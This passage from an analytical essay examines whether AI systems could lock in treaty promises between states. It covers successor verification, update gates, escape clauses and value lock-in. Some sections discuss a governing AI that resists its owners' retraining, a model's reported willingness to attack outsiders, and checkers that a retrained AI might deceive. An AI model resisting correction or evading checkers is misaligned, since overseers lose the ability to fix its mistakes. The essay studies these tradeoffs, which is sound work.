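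The rule also has to work almost every time. If a new version replaced the old one four times per period, each handover would need about a 99.3% chance of preserving the promise to keep the total risk at 2.8%, even if nothing else could go wrong. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult because developers cannot yet reliably steer even one generation of AI.

#### Trusting a more capable system

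To apply the rule, system n may have to judge a system much more capable than itself. It can't predict everything n+1 will do, because if it could, it would be just as capable. Researchers call reasoning under this limit *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. System n would similarly have to establish what n+1 was trying to do without predicting its actions.

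In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem for agents that act only on mathematical proof. They wanted *tiling* agents, which approve of successors built to the same pattern as themselves. Löb's theorem, which allows two FairBots to cooperate, causes trouble here:

1. System n+1 will take an action once it has proved that the action keeps the promise.
2. Before building n+1, system n must therefore prove that whatever n+1 proves about the promise is true.
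3. If both use the same proof system, n must prove that its own proofs are reliable. That is, for every action, if there is a proof that the action keeps the promise, then it does keep the promise.
4. By Löb's theorem, n can then prove that *every* action keeps the promise, including an invasion.

System n can avoid this by giving n+1 a weaker proof system whose reliability it can prove, but if every generation does the same, each can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses ways to stop this decline, so that each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

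*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results so far apply only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. This may be less of a drawback for a promise of restraint, which sets a minimum standard rather than a goal to maximize. A bigger problem is that today's AI systems do not choose their actions by proving theorems, so system n would probably have to test and inspect system n+1, much as the declining power inspects system n.

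#### Automatic approval and gradual drift

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in general, no automatic gate can approve all the updates that improve an AI and no others. For any gate, they construct an update that first computes the gate's decision on it, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that never approves a bad update must therefore reject some good ones.

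The declining power would not mind this, because a gate that rejected every update would be perfectly safe for it. The rising power would progress more slowly because of the caution, and might fall behind other countries that had not bound themselves.

If a gate relies on a limited set of tests, successive governing AIs might get better at passing the treaty tests while becoming less committed to the treaty. Moser and colleagues describe a similar pattern, a chain of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true quality falls.

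*AGI and Lock-in* suggests countering such drift by consulting fresh copies of the original AI before important decisions. Several copies could learn about the situation in different ways and then vote. Voting would cancel out random errors but not a flaw that all the copies shared. The original AI might also be unable to understand a much more advanced successor.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems should require a proof with every modification. Such a proof might show that the new software still sends every military order through a treaty check, but not that the new AI would keep the promise.

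### The conflict with corrigibility

Most of these barriers would also stop engineers who only wanted to fix a mistake. Safety researchers value *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to let its operators correct, retrain or shut it down, because developers often get a model's behavior wrong at first. Anthropic could at least try to correct Claude Mythos 5's willingness to attack outsiders, because the model did not prevent its developers from replacing it.

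An AI that protects its promise from its owners is deliberately not corrigible. Patell and Guest acknowledge that their succession rule would suppress corrigibility, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. They also warn that the same technology could make a badly chosen or malicious principle permanent.

Suppose the treaty guarantees free passage through a strait, and training has left the AI with a slightly mistaken idea of what this means. During an epidemic, it refuses to quarantine infected ships. When engineers try to retrain it, the AI sees its owners trying to make it allow something it believes the treaty forbids. Leaders who wanted to betray the declining power would do the same thing. Unless the AI can tell a correction from a betrayal, it has to resist both or give in to both.

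#### Protecting a single clause

One reply is that the AI could resist only changes to the clause that protects the declining power's survival and share. *Treaty-Following AI* describes agents with a similar limit, which refuse only orders that would breach the treaty. Engineers could still correct how the AI ran hospitals, collected taxes or defended the country against other enemies. The two states would have to get only that clause right before making it permanent.

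This is hard to achieve by training. A trained model does not store the clause in a separate place, so changes made for one purpose can affect other behavior. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. An engineer who retrained the governing AI to run hospitals better might therefore weaken the promise by accident. To prevent this, the AI would have to examine every proposed change and reject any that seemed risky, which would give it a veto over far more than one clause.

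How the AI applies the clause also depends on what it believes. Researchers have tried to implant false beliefs in models so that they give useless answers to dangerous questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes these methods as unreliable so far, but better ones would let leaders get around the clause without changing it. They could train the AI to believe that the declining power had given up its rights in the strait, or had just launched an attack. To prevent this, the AI would have to resist changes to its beliefs about the treaty, the other state and the military situation. But it could be wrong about any of these, and a mistaken belief that an attack had begun would be especially dangerous to leave uncorrected.

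#### A separate checker

It may be better to keep the clause outside the AI. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* mentions restricting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite. Two states could go further and put a separate checking system between the governing AI and its weapons. Changing the checker would require both states' signatures, but the rising power could retrain the governing AI however it liked, so that AI would be fully corrigible. The checker would block only orders that breached the clause.

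However, the checker would have to work out what an order meant, partly from information supplied by the governing AI. Leaders could retrain the governing AI to disguise an attack, and new versions would get better at this while the checker stayed the same. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that supervisors who know less than the system they supervise could not judge its every action but might still prevent catastrophic ones. A checker could probably recognize a full-scale invasion, but it would have more trouble with twenty small measures that gradually deprived the declining power of its share. Many of those measures might not involve weapons.

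In the running example, protecting the declining power's survival would not be enough, because that power would still attack to avoid losing its share. But a war between nuclear powers would usually hurt the declining power more than losing its share would, so the binding might only need to protect that power's survival.

The checker could also contain mistakes. Both states would have reason to sign a correction if a mistake harmed them both, for instance by making the checker confuse an accident with an attack. But if the checker wrongly blocked the rising power from defending itself against a third country, the declining power might refuse to sign or demand large concessions. The rising power could then do little except try to break the lock, and the barriers would have to be strong enough to prevent that.

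## The cost of giving up flexibility

A governing AI could understand its promise perfectly and keep it, and the result could still be a disaster, because the promise may be a bad one. Whoever writes the promise has to settle its terms before knowing the conditions in which the AI will apply them. A government that had made a bad promise would normally renegotiate, bend the rules, or break its word and accept the consequences. Once it has locked the promise into its AI, it has given up most of these remedies.

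### Promises about an unfamiliar future

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes three kinds of ignorance that negotiators face before advanced AI arrives. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. Under *indeterminacy*, they cannot even list the outcomes, as when someone rolls a die from a closed bag without knowing how many sides it has. Under *unfamiliarity*, they may know what is coming but have no experience of it, as when someone travels to a country for the first time. Negotiators can handle uncertainty by writing a clause for each outcome, but they can't do this for outcomes they have not imagined or do not understand.

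Suppose the guarantee of free passage through the strait covers every ship registered in the declining power. If a third country went to war with the rising power, the declining power could register that country's supply ships, perhaps for a fee, without breaking the letter of the deal, and the governing AI would have to let them through. Shipping might also change so much that nobody knows whether the guarantee covers a swarm of underwater drones.

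*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, explains that some deals are possible only while both sides are unsure who will come out ahead. In its example, two powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has little reason to share. The two powers therefore can't solve the problem by waiting until the future is clearer, and have to make the promise when they know least about how it will work out.

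The running example gives a rough idea of how much risk the rising power can accept before binding becomes worse than war. With a promised share of 0.6, it gets 4 from binding and 3 from war. Suppose that, with probability r, honoring the terms lowers its payoff by 5, for instance because it has to let an invader's supplies through. Binding is then worth 4 − 5r on average, which is more than 3 only if r is below 0.2. If a new emergency of this kind could arise in every later period, the risk would have to stay below about 2.2% per period.

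Promising a smaller share would leave the rising power more margin for bad luck and its own mistakes, but it would reassure the declining power less. At a share of 0.55, binding is worthwhile for the rising power as long as r is below 0.3, but the declining power tolerates a failure probability of only 0.12 instead of 0.22.

Fixed punishments could also be triggered by a false alarm. Forethought discusses AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, like a more refined version of "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for striking back after a nuclear attack. As with automatic degradation, an override to guard against false alarms would weaken the threat. If a false alarm permanently took away the rising power's whole share, a risk of about 3.7% per period would be enough to make binding worse than war.

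### Commitment against discretion

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its model of self-binding from Homer. Ulysses had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them. He told them to ignore his pleas and to untie him once the ship was out of earshot. His binding was therefore temporary, and people he trusted could tell when to end it.

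Elster was more cautious in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that constitution-makers often want to bind other people rather than themselves, and that an overly rigid constitution can stop a government from dealing with an emergency. He also discussed milder devices, such as delay, which gives passions time to cool. Norway, for example, requires a general election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and the vote on it.

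Economists have studied the same tension in inflation policy. A government that has promised stable prices can later raise employment for a while by letting prices rise unexpectedly. Workers and firms foresee this and set higher wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker resists the temptation, and inflation falls. But after a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, the banker allows bigger swings in employment than society would like. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

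By analogy, a governing AI could value the promise far more than its leaders do, but not infinitely. It would keep the promise in ordinary times and break it to avert a catastrophe. But a large enough gain from betrayal would outweigh any finite value placed on the promise, just as it would outweigh a fixed penalty. Engineers could try to make the AI consider only the disasters that a breach would prevent and ignore what the state could gain. Later leaders would then have a strong incentive to describe a missed conquest as a disaster.

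A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, offers a neater solution for economies in which unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. The banker keeps society's priorities but aims for an inflation rate lower by enough to offset the temptation. This removes the bias without distorting the response to shocks. Two states could imitate this by promising 0.65 and expecting the AI's leaders to reduce it to 0.6. That might work for a small and predictable temptation, but not for leaders who could take 0.9.

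#### A floor with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study how much freedom a person should leave to a later self who is tempted to overspend but may also have a genuine need to spend. The person has to trade commitment against flexibility because only the later self knows how great the need is. If outsiders could verify the need, a contract could make spending depend on it, and the trade-off would disappear.

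The best arrangement in the model always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions that minimum is the only rule. People with modest needs save more than the minimum, while those who report the greatest needs all save exactly that amount. Freedom to spend beyond a certain point has no value, because a tempted person would use it to spend more than the earlier self would approve of in any circumstances.

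When temptation is strong, the best rule can allow no discretion. Suppose there are only two levels of need, and spending now is twice as valuable at the higher level. If temptation makes a person count later consumption at less than half its proper weight, the best rule allows the same spending at both levels. Leaders who could raise their share from 0.4 to 0.9 by claiming an emergency are in a similar position.

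Amador and colleagues suggest applying their results to caps on government spending, and Halac and Yared extend the approach to governments whose economic troubles persist from one period to the next. A binding could similarly set a floor on what the declining power receives. Since later leaders would presumably give no more than the floor, it has to be worth more than the 5 that the declining power could get by attacking. A floor can still leave those leaders plenty of choice about how to provide the required total. If the treaty guaranteed a value instead of a particular right, the rising power could close the strait during an invasion and compensate the declining power for the lost passage with money or territory. The two sides would need to agree on how to value passage, money and territory against one another.

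### Escape at a price

Most trade agreements contain an *escape clause*, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why this can make cooperation more durable. In its model, two governments promise each other low trade barriers, but each faces unpredictable pressure from firms at home that want protection. If one government breaks its promise, the other stops cooperating for good. If it uses the escape clause instead, it incurs a penalty, k, and both return to cooperation in the next period.

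A government keeps its promise whenever the gain from raising barriers is below k, the price of using the escape clause. When the gain is higher, it pays to use the clause. It abandons the agreement only if both the gain and the price exceed a critical level, K, at which paying to stay in is no better than leaving. If the price is too low, governments use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, no government uses the clause, and a severe shock ends the agreement.

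The trade record fits this pattern loosely. Under the main American escape clause, industries and officials started 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries received protection. Antidumping duties are easier to use, because a country that accuses a foreign exporter of selling at unfairly low prices owes it no compensation. Countries worldwide invoked antidumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and 2001.

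Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. They draw on Fearon's argument that the longer an agreement will last, the harder each side bargains over its terms, because it will be bound by them for longer. A permanent binding is the extreme case of a long agreement. Two powers that knew they could adjust the terms later might settle sooner, which matters when one of them is considering an attack.

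In the running example, suppose a clause lets the rising power suspend the promised share for one period. Using it gains the rising power 0.5, and in a real emergency also avoids the loss of 5. A price between 0.5 and 5 for using the clause would discourage the rising power from inventing an emergency without stopping it from using the clause in a real one. If the price is 1, paid to the declining power, the rising power loses only 0.5 overall in a real emergency, so binding is better than war whatever the value of r. The declining power loses 0.5 and receives 1, so it has no reason to object.

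In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments pay the price voluntarily because they want cooperation to continue. A dominant state may not care whether it continues, so the governing AI would have to collect the payment before suspending anything. The treaty should also set the price as a multiple of the suspended share, so that it grows with the economy.

#### What the clause suspends

The declining power mainly worries that later leaders will abuse the clause. How much abuse it can tolerate depends on what it would lose. Suppose the binding already has a 0.15 chance of failing for other reasons, and a successful abuse would cancel the promise permanently and without compensation. If a is the independent chance of abuse, the promise has a 0.85 × (1 − a) chance of surviving both risks. The declining power can tolerate a total risk of 0.22, so a can be no more than about 0.082.

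If the clause instead suspends the share for a single period, the declining power loses a tenth as much from abuse. It can then tolerate about an 85% chance of abuse, even without compensation. A strict time limit therefore reassures it more than a very careful judge would.

This holds only if the AI continues to protect the declining power from attack while the share is suspended. The rising power could destroy its rival in a single period without that protection. An escape clause should therefore cover payments, passage and similar benefits, but not the ban on conquest.

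### Argentina's currency law

In 1989, inflation in Argentina exceeded 3,000%, and few people believed the government when it promised to stop printing money. In 1991, Congress passed the Convertibility Law, which pegged the currency to the dollar. From 1992, one new peso was worth one dollar. The central bank had to back the money it issued with reserves, so the government could no longer pay its bills by printing more. The commitment worked, and by 1994 inflation was below 5%.

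Congress could repeal the law at any time, but repeal became more harmful, and so more difficult, as people came to rely on the law. Households and firms that earned pesos had trusted it enough to borrow in dollars, and a devaluation would have ruined many of them.

The law had no provision for hard times. In the late 1990s the dollar rose against other currencies, and the peso rose with it. Argentina went into recession in 1998, and in January 1999 Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Other countries might have devalued too, but Argentina had to wait for wages and prices to come down. In June 2001 the government had the law changed so that the peso would eventually follow the euro as well as the dollar. The change was modest, but investors could see from it that the link could change.

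Savers withdrew their deposits, and in December 2001 the government limited withdrawals. Deadly riots followed, the president resigned, and his successor stopped payments on much of the public debt. Congress ended the peso's link to the dollar in January 2002. By mid-2002 a dollar cost almost four pesos, and over the whole year the economy shrank by about 11%. Economists disagree about how much of this the law caused, since the government had also borrowed heavily, which the law did not prevent.

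The collapse resembles what Rosendorff and Milner expect when the penalty for escape is too high, which is that a government holds on through moderate trouble and then abandons the commitment entirely. They don't compare trade-style flexibility with a case like this, but they do describe gentler exits from fixed exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system after the Second World War, a country in "fundamental disequilibrium" could devalue, but it needed the International Monetary Fund's approval for a change of more than 10%.

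People who had relied on Argentina's promise lost out when it suddenly ended. The government converted their dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 per dollar, far below what a dollar soon cost. A declining power could suffer in the same way if the rising power's leaders grew desperate and broke a binding they had no lawful way to relax. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance of an emergency, and leaders with no legal escape would manage to break the binding half the time. That adds 0.1 to the failure probability. An escape clause that removed this danger would make the declining power safer even if it brought a 0.05 chance of abuse.

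The comparison has limits, because Argentina's Congress could always end its experiment. If an AI had enforced the law, the slump might have continued until somebody found a way to disable the AI.

### Who can open the exit

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do. According to O'Keefe, no state has ever won a court case on this ground. A binding would still need its own exits, because a rising power could hardly withdraw on the ground that it had become stronger when both sides foresaw that and made the treaty because of it.

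| Exit | Who opens it | What it is good for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Both states | Mistakes that hurt both | One side holds out, or the other threatens it |
| Outside arbiter | A panel, a court or a trusted AI | Disputes over what the terms require | Bias, intimidation or repeated requests |
| Observable trigger | Agreed sensors and rules | Attacks by third countries | Staged events and false alarms |
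| Notice period | The rising power, after a delay | Terms that slowly go out of date | The rival is too weak to use the time |
| Expiry | A date or an agreed condition | A temporary imbalance of power | The rival is still defenseless when it comes |

**Mutual consent** is hardest to abuse, but it gives the declining power a veto when the rising power most needs release. If release from the terms would save the rising power 5, the declining power can demand almost 5 for its consent, and the limit on r stays close to 0.2. If the two sides split the saving equally, the limit rises to 0.4. A treaty duty to renegotiate may not help much, because "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree," as a tribunal put it in a 1982 dispute between Kuwait and an oil company.

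O'Keefe also warns that renegotiation goes badly for a party whose bargaining power has collapsed in the meantime. A dominant state might obtain its rival's consent by threatening economic ruin. He proposes settling in advance what happens if talks fail, for example by imposing a heavy penalty on the stronger party. The treaty could set similar limits on what the declining power may demand in return for its consent.

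An outside arbiter can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw. O'Keefe gives two shipping examples from American contract law. A shipowner does not have to deliver to a port where rebels threaten to sink every arriving vessel. But a carrier whose usual route through the Suez Canal closes must still deliver at the agreed price, even though going around Africa makes the trip 13,000 miles instead of 10,000. No simple rule separates these cases, so a judge has to decide whether the change destroyed a basic assumption of the contract.

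Large construction projects often have a dispute board, usually three neutral experts who follow the work from the start and can rule quickly. Two states could set up something similar, though they should name a body to appoint the experts rather than name the experts, who may die or retire. They would also have to limit how often leaders could apply for release. If each unjustified request had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five would succeed would be almost 10%, more than the 8.5% that the declining power could accept for a permanent release.

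Forethought suggests that the parties could let a future AI model they agree on void a deal if it concludes that one of them seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time. The model would have to distinguish such a mistake from mere regret. A rising power is certain to feel regret, because once it is strong it would be better off if it had never promised anything.

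**A trigger on observable events** needs no judge and comes closest to the ideal case in which outsiders can verify the need. It could work well for something conspicuous, such as an invasion by a third country. But precise rules also get some cases wrong. O'Keefe gives the example of a speed limit, which forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. The more unfamiliar the future, the more often a rule written today would allow exit at the wrong time. Later leaders could also stage the event, so the trigger should release only the benefits that the AI can safely suspend.

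**A notice period** lets the rising power leave for any reason, but only after a delay. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, by giving six months' notice in December 2001. Russia could tolerate this because it still had enough missiles to retaliate. A declining power without such a deterrent could do little to protect itself in six months.

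However, a much longer notice period could prevent a war. In the running example, the declining power prefers waiting to attacking if a share of 0.6 is sure to last 16 periods. Notice of 16 periods would therefore be enough, even if the declining power expected the rising power to give notice on the first day. Such a slow exit would be useless in an emergency, but it would let the rising power leave a treaty that had gradually stopped making sense.

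**An expiry date** works similarly. If a promise of 0.6 ended after 16 periods, the rising power could dictate terms afterward, so the promise would be worth about 4.9 to it, compared with 4 for a permanent one. The rising power could also tolerate a higher risk of damaging emergencies, about 5.4% per period instead of 2.2%. If the declining power expected to be destroyed when the promise ended, and counted that as a loss of 10, the promise would have to last 27 periods.

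Forethought suggests that two powers could first make a deal about the resources they expect to use within 20 years, and agree to negotiate about the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources were. But in the later negotiation between the two powers, the stronger one would dictate the terms, and both might race for advantage beforehand, especially if the balance of power was still shifting when the first deal ran out.

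The promise could instead expire once the balance of power has settled, in line with Patell and Guest's point that restraint may not have to last forever. The treaty must define "settled", because a balance can settle with one side helpless. It would be safer for the promise to expire only when the declining power can again defend itself, for instance because its nuclear forces could survive a first strike by the rising power's AI-designed weapons.

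The rising power could then regain its freedom sooner by letting its rival rebuild its defenses, or even by helping. The declining power should have to agree that the condition has been met, since it is the best judge of whether its forces would survive. But it might refuse to agree so that it can keep collecting its share. The treaty could therefore end the payments on a fixed date and keep only the ban on conquest until both sides agree that the ban is no longer needed.

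## When a binding promise becomes value lock-in

A ban on conquest that holds until both states agree to lift it might hold forever. Few people would object to that, but the methods that protect the ban would work for any other rule too. Engineers who could make a governing AI refuse to attack another state, whatever its owners later wanted, could also make it enforce a religion or keep one family in power. The result could be *value lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can revise it.

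In one respect, rulers would find it easier to lock in their values than to bind themselves to a promise. A binding has to hold against leaders who want to escape it, whereas rulers who want their values to last would guard the AI's weights and report any tampering. A state that knew how to make a binding irreversible could therefore probably entrench its ideology too, as long as nobody outside could overthrow it.

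### How AI could preserve any goal

The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and promised in the names of his monuments that they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments came down. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman mention him in *AGI and Lock-in*, where they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove most of the reasons such attempts fail. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their three-step argument is about what would be feasible, not what people are likely to do.

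#### Preserving the goal

A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about its meaning. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that understood the goal and consult fresh copies of it. The mind might be an AI designed for this purpose or, if the technology existed, a digital emulation of a human brain.

Computers can keep stored data from decaying by correcting errors in it. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between one check and the next. If a computer keeps three copies and restores the majority value, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 3 in a million. With seven copies, it is about 3.5 in 100 billion. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

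#### Carrying out the goal

The institution also needs AI systems that keep pursuing the goal as they learn. Nobody yet knows how to build them reliably, but a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's developers. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive because the institution could ban competitors. Their values would not have to be exactly right either. An AI that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases, provided it stopped every serious attempt to use such weapons.

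Engineers can now easily retrain a model to drop its refusals. This is a bigger problem for a binding promise in the near future than for lock-in later, because an institution that controlled everyone with access to the weights would have less need for tamper-resistant weights.

Learning might still change an AI's values. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs that this has happened:

- The AI now wants something that plainly contradicts the original goal.
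- An unchanged copy of the AI objects when it hears an honest summary of the newer version's reasoning.
- Several copies reach different conclusions because they heard the same arguments in a different order.

If the institution could not resolve such a disagreement, it could pick a safe option and keep its AI systems away from whatever had caused it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry, or even technological progress, to prevent unfamiliar questions from arising. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because the institution would stop anyone from discovering the incoherence.

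#### Preventing disruption

Past regimes have fallen to invaders and rebels, or changed when a leader died or a new technology favored different values. A leader's death may matter less than one would expect, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

An institution that already dominated the world, and had loyal AGI to run it, would have little to fear from any of these. It would have no foreign rivals, its rulers would not age if they were AI systems, and it could watch everyone else. In 2022, eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person constantly for a year would have cost about $88,000. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per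 decade, and a hundredfold drop would reduce the cost to less than $900.

Natural disasters would be unlikely to end the lock-in either. The estimated risk that one will destroy humanity or permanently end its civilization is about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI systems could survive a famine because they would not need crops. The main remaining threats to the lock-in would be alien civilizations and, eventually, the exhaustion of usable energy.

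Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third steps solid. They are somewhat less certain of the second because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could keep its values stable for millions of years if it was willing to stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years.

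The third step assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers created it together. A rising power with a decisive strategic advantage would also meet this condition. Lock-in is therefore most feasible when a declining power most needs a promise of restraint.

### From a long promise to a permanent one

A promise can prevent a war without lasting nearly that long. In the running example, a declining power that is promised a share of 0.6 can tolerate a 2.8% risk per period that the binding fails. A binding with that risk has about an even chance of failing within 25 periods. If a period is a year, a binding with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly risk about 40,000 times lower.

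But a temporary arrangement might extend itself. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for a process in which short periods of entrenchment turn into longer ones. For example, the leaders of a world government might at first secure their power for only a limited time. If they used each secure decade to develop technology that would protect them for more than another decade, their rule might never end. They also wouldn't have to decide at the start exactly which values to preserve.

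Something similar could happen to a governing AI without any ambitious ruler. Suppose two states tell it to protect their treaty and let it improve its own safeguards. After 25 years of improvements, it might be far harder to change than either state had intended. The states could reduce this risk by requiring both signatures to strengthen the safeguards as well as to weaken them.

Agreements might also grow broader. Some writers on AI expect small deals enforced by AI to lead, perhaps quickly, to a permanent settlement of who holds military power. Armies are expensive, and states that trusted an AI to enforce one agreement would have less reason to keep paying for weapons in case of another dispute. If they could all accept some settlement, they might rather give up their weapons for good than leave the balance of power open to challenge.

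Such a peace would reflect the distribution of power on the day they made it. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders instead of their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take what they wanted from everyone else and make that permanent too.

Deals might not always grow this way. In the running example, the rising power gets more from a promise that expires after 16 periods than from a permanent one, so it has no reason to extend the shorter promise if that is enough to prevent war. A state might also find the stakes so high that it attacks before anyone can make a deal. But leaders who feared their own people or successors could want a permanent settlement however much it harmed their country.

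In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, roughly the range of how good or bad it might be, will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of this to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions first among the possible causes. MacAskill is not very confident that such events will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to make work on steering them very valuable.

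### The long reflection

One response is to postpone permanent decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future to aim for. During this period, which he and MacAskill call the *long reflection*, people would avoid irreversible choices as far as they could. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill argued against locking in present Western values. He said people should work out what is morally right so that the future isn't left to "whichever happened to win out".

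A binding could help protect such a period. If one state conquered the others while they were still debating, its rulers could end the debate. A ban on conquest would keep several societies in existence, so an idea that one suppressed might survive in another. But a ban that nobody can repeal is itself an irreversible choice.

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a footnote in *The Precipice* suggests reducing this tension by locking in only the minimization of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly see some merit in an institution that resists all change except through a few endorsed routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A rule that stopped any state from imposing its values on others by force might fit this description.

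Even so, the states would be guessing what people would conclude after further reflection. People might decide after a century that separate sovereign states had been a mistake. Or they might discover that a protected state was causing terrible suffering to beings whose interests nobody had recognized when the treaty was signed. Other states could argue with it, stop trading with it and take in refugees, but their AI systems would not let them invade. This restriction is probably worth accepting, because conquerors have often claimed a moral insight they did not have.

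A ban on conquest would also leave much of the long reflection unprotected. Somebody would still have to stop states from taking other irreversible steps, such as seizing most of the resources in space. A body strong enough to stop them could also lock in its own values, and it might never declare the debate finished. The debate could also go badly, for instance if AI systems designed to persuade people drowned out honest argument.

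### Deals that cannot wait

Waiting has a downside too. In Forethought's example of two powers that might each end up with either 10,000 units of resources or 1, the gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. That gain is what remains after each side receives just enough to prefer the deal to the gamble.

| Chance that the leading power wins everything | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
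|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides can accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. The odds may move in either direction, but a move toward certainty reduces the gain from a deal by more than an equal move toward even odds increases it. The two powers should therefore expect to lose something by waiting, even if one of them is already ahead.

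Forethought also gives reasons for outsiders to want such a deal. A single victor could impose one set of values on everyone, whereas two or more centers of power would make it possible for people to compare systems and leave a bad one. This is a serious reply to anyone who would put off all binding agreements until after a long reflection, because if the powers wait and one of them wins outright, the reflection may never happen.

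These figures assume, however, that both leaders care about the order of magnitude of what they get. To a leader who valued every unit equally, a half chance of 10,000 and a half chance of 1 would be worth 5,000.5, slightly more than an even split. If both leaders valued units equally, no deal could satisfy them both. A ruler who wanted to convert the whole world to one ideology might think this way, and that ruler's victory would be especially dangerous.

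#### Safeguards for early deals

Forethought's main concern about early deals is that people may make them before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they soon sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became very rich.

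Forethought suggests providing ways to cancel a badly judged deal and requiring the parties to show that they understand what they are agreeing to. Society could also cap anyone's stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, and forbid certain uses of what they gain, such as building weapons.

These suggestions are mainly for deals between individuals, and the cap would be hard to apply to a rising power. In the running example, a promise limited to 10% of the disputed good would be useless, because the declining power could get 0.1 per period without any promise. A cap would work only if the dispute concerned a small part of what the rising power would eventually own, which might be true if AI greatly enlarged the economy. The treaty could then name particular territories and resources instead of promising a share of everything.

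MacAskill favors making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless their members reauthorize them. His example is Intelsat, the American-led organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it in 1964 under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into effect in 1973. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

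But Intelsat's members still needed one another when they negotiated the permanent terms, whereas a dominant state deciding whether to reauthorize a ban on conquering its rival would need nobody else. If it could end the ban by refusing to renew it, the promise would last only until the first vote. If the rival also had to agree to end the ban, the ban could become permanent. Reauthorization suits the other parts of a binding better, such as payments, inspection bodies and any powers the AI has over its own country's citizens.

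### Whether a ban on conquest is a value

A supporter of binding might reply that a ban on conquest is too narrow to count as value lock-in. A state could obey it under a democratic or a religious government and change its mind about almost everything else. *AGI and Lock-in* defines global value lock-in as the values that powerful actors might ever adopt shrinking to a much smaller set. This definition supports the reply, because a ban on one kind of action leaves most of those values available.

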